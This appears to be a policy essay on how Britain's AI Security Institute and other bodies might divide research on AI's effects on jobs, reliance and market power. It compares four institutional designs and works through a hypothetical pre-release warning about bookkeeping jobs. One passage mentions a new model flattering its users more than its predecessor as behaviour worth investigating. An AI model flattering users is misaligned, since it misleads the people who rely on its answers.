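In May 2026 AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft that covers societal resilience as well as dangerous capabilities and safeguards, so societal research has not put every company off. This is weak evidence, because a company that welcomes research on how people use AI safely may still resist research on whether the company itself has too much power.

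AISI would be freer to publish unwelcome findings if companies had to give it access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a legal power to require this access among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. But it notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, so a British law could be hard to enforce against a company whose own government objected.

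#### Political durability

A body that studies jobs, fairness or misinformation has to work on subjects that divide political parties. Supporters of a narrow remit can point out that in 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had a very broad remit. AISI, by contrast, has survived a change of governing party and the abolition of its department.

But the American centre has an even narrower remit, and it has still lost its leaders and stopped publishing research. Support from the government of the day seems to matter more than the breadth of the remit.

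#### Powers that other agencies already have

Araujo and colleagues argue that jobs such as distributing welfare need elaborate procedures to keep them fair and transparent, and that these procedures would slow down a small technical body. They also report complaints that institutes duplicate the work of existing organisations. A large team of labour economists at AISI would now duplicate the work of the AI Economics Institute.

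The argument for assigning these effects to another body is persuasive for jobs and market power, because labour ministries and competition authorities have money or legal powers that a testing institute lacks. It is much less persuasive for people's reliance on AI, because no existing agency has a comparable duty to deal with that reliance.

### The case for a wider remit

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), a position paper, argues that researchers have concentrated on misuse and existential risk at the expense of AI's longer-term effects on society. It draws partly on the gradual disempowerment argument of Kulveit and colleagues, and recommends five things:

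- support for workers who lose their jobs
- promotion of workers' interests
- open training data, with royalties for creative workers
- better detection and watermarking of AI-generated content
- wider participation in AI policy.

Of these proposals, only detection and watermarking resemble what a testing institute does. The others need ministers, trade unions, courts or legislatures, so the paper makes a better case for action by governments than by security institutes.

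#### Early knowledge of models

A security institute may test a model before its release, while a labour ministry usually has to wait until the release to find out what the model can do. But a few weeks' notice is of limited use when employers may take years to adopt a model.

Forecasting from trends gives much longer notice. AISI has already measured how quickly models are improving at cyber tasks, and it could do the same for office work. If the length of bookkeeping task that models could complete doubled every five months, they would go from one-hour tasks today to eight-hour tasks in 15 months. That is long enough for a college to change a course, and AISI could publish the forecast using only models already on sale. The trend might not continue, so the forecast would need regular checking.

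The lack of a warning should not reassure anyone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that a test can show that a model has a particular capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

#### Effects that nobody has to watch

AISI's studies of persuasion and companionship are the best practical argument for a wider remit. Britain would know less about both subjects if AISI had studied only weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The persuasion experiments needed engineers who could train models and social scientists who could run large trials, and few public bodies have both.

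Without such work, governments tend to focus on risks from models and their developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, including incident reporting, power to stop a release and protection for whistleblowers, but none is specifically about jobs, reliance on AI or market power. The committee took evidence on AI and the workforce in April and calls its report the first in a series, so it may return to these subjects.

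But a wider research programme would not give AISI power over the effects it found, and AISI has not asked for such power even in its main field. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to contribute to standards instead. The committee likewise concludes that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks to accept.

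### Four ways to divide the work

#### A societal team inside the institute

AISI already has two such teams, so this is the easiest arrangement to continue. The researchers work alongside people who test models and can quickly investigate odd behaviour, such as a new model flattering its users more than the last one. A team of ten would cost about £1 million a year on the assumption above, plus any grants.

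Its main weakness is that nobody has to act on its findings. Working with companies is also a risk. Microsoft can tell AISI how organisations use AI, but it sells AI tools to many of those organisations, so it has an interest in the results.

#### A lead agency for each effect

The government could instead name one agency to lead on each effect, and have the security institute supply technical forecasts.

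Britain does something similar for floods. After severe flooding in 2007, the Met Office and the Environment Agency set up the Flood Forecasting Centre, which combines expertise in weather and rivers. The Centre produces forecasts, and the Environment Agency uses them to issue warnings and prepare flood defences.

Covering AI would add fairly little cost where a suitable agency already exists. The government has given the AI Economics Institute £23 million, and the institute already plans to work with AISI on employment forecasts.

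Forecasting is the weakest point. Meteorologists can check their forecasts against the weather every day, but nobody has a long record of predicting how AI will affect an occupation. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a critique of estimates of which jobs AI could affect, argues that policymakers also need to know when to start a particular response and what evidence would justify it. A lead agency would have to set those conditions in advance, or it might not know how to respond even to a good forecast.

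#### An independent observatory

An observatory could specialise in measurement and have a legal right to companies' data. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) lists what the observatory would ideally track over time: who does which tasks, how much they use AI, what skills and training they have, how well and how fast they work, and when employers introduce AI or reorganise jobs around it. According to the paper, such data rarely exist in full, partly because governments did not design standard labour statistics to track work done with AI.

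The Office of Financial Research is a close precedent from American finance. Congress created it in 2010 because regulators who each watched their own part of the financial system had missed risks building up across it. The office can subpoena data from financial companies, and a levy on large banks pays for it. At its height it had around 200 staff and a budget of about $100 million a year.

The office's main weakness is that it cannot make regulators act on its findings. It is also part of the Treasury, and the first Trump administration cut its budget and staff substantially. An AI observatory would need more legal independence, especially if it studied the government's own use of AI.

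Britain may not need a new body to collect much of this information. The Statistics of Trade Act 1947 lets the government compel businesses to answer statistical surveys, so the Office for National Statistics could ask large employers about AI and staffing. Collecting detailed records of how people use chatbots would raise harder questions about privacy.

#### A legal duty to assess and respond

Parliament could require the government to publish a regular assessment of the four effects and explain what it would do about them.

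The Climate Change Act 2008 works this way. At least every five years, ministers must give Parliament an assessment of the risks climate change poses to the UK, followed by a programme for dealing with them. The independent Climate Change Committee advises on the risks and reports on progress, and ministers have to reply. The committee has a few dozen staff and costs a few million pounds a year. AI changes much faster than the climate, so a yearly assessment of its risks would make more sense.

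The duty's main weakness is that ministers can meet it by publishing a document and then do very little. In 2025 the Climate Change Committee found that preparations for a warmer climate had barely improved in two years. But its reports gave MPs and journalists an independent account of the failure, and they have no such account of the effects of AI.

Thresholds would make an AI assessment harder to ignore. For example, ministers could have to explain themselves if entry-level hiring in a large occupation fell by a fifth in a year. The committee of MPs put the lack of defined harms and acceptable levels of risk first among the ten gaps it identified.

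### A warning before release

Suppose that in March AISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it can do 80% of the work of bookkeepers and payroll clerks. In this example, 300,000 people in Britain do these jobs. The model has passed all its security tests, and the developer plans to release it in six weeks.

No British body could stop the release, and none should on these grounds, because the model would be doing lawful work well. The government can still use the six weeks to prepare.

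The first decision would be what AISI could share. The developer gave access voluntarily and would expect its plans to stay confidential. Early news could also move the share prices of accountancy and outsourcing companies. AISI could refer only to "a forthcoming model", but there are so few leading developers that people might guess whose it was. The safest option is a general forecast, based on public evidence, that models will probably reach this level within a year.

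| Design | Who is told before release | What AISI could share | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal team inside AISI | The team at once, then Cabinet Office ministers | Full results inside AISI, and a summary for ministers | Ministers, if they choose to |
| Lead agency | Named officials at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) | The occupation and likely date, without the developer's name, if the access agreement allows it | DWP, within weeks |
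| Observatory | Its director, if AISI has permission | The same limited summary | No one at the observatory, though it could demand data after release |
| Legal duty | The officials writing the next assessment | A summary for those officials, with publication after release | Ministers, who must eventually respond |

A societal team could raise the alarm quickly if ministers wanted to listen. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter to the Prime Minister is dated 29 November 2026, and his office published it the next day. He also wrote about AI to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question him (*PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, 2026). But his office controlled the publication, and a government facing an election might be much less willing to publish a warning about 300,000 office jobs.

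A **lead agency** could do more with the same information. In six weeks, DWP could brief jobcentres in towns with large payroll offices, ask colleges to review their bookkeeping courses before September, and ask the ONS to survey accountancy firms, though it could not retrain many clerks. These steps are cheap and would be worthwhile even if employers adopted the model slowly. The developer also has less to fear from DWP than from the Competition and Markets Authority, because DWP does not regulate AI companies.

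Larger spending should wait for evidence of adoption. If employers of 5% of the clerks gave the model every task it could do, the same output would need 12,000 fewer full-time-equivalent jobs (300,000 × 0.8 × 0.05). At 50%, the figure would be 120,000. DWP cannot tell from AISI's test which is more likely, but an observatory could start to find out within months of the release.

A legal duty would be the slowest route. If the government published its assessment every November and ministers had three months to respond, their answer could come in February, 11 months after the test. Parliament could shorten the delay by requiring an urgent notice when a forecast crossed an agreed threshold.

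The American centre would struggle to pass on a similar warning because its testing taskforce did not include the Labor Department in March 2026. The European Union's AI Office can demand information from developers, but it must protect their trade secrets, and member states run the jobcentres.

For jobs, the best arrangement in Britain would probably combine a lead agency with a legal duty to respond, and use the ONS's existing powers to collect data. AISI would need permission to tell named officials which kinds of work a new model can do, but not a much wider remit. For people's reliance on AI, AISI should keep its societal teams at least until another body has a clear duty to take over.

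AISI should negotiate that permission in its access agreements now. A developer is more likely to accept a general rule than a request to share damaging news about a model it is about to launch.
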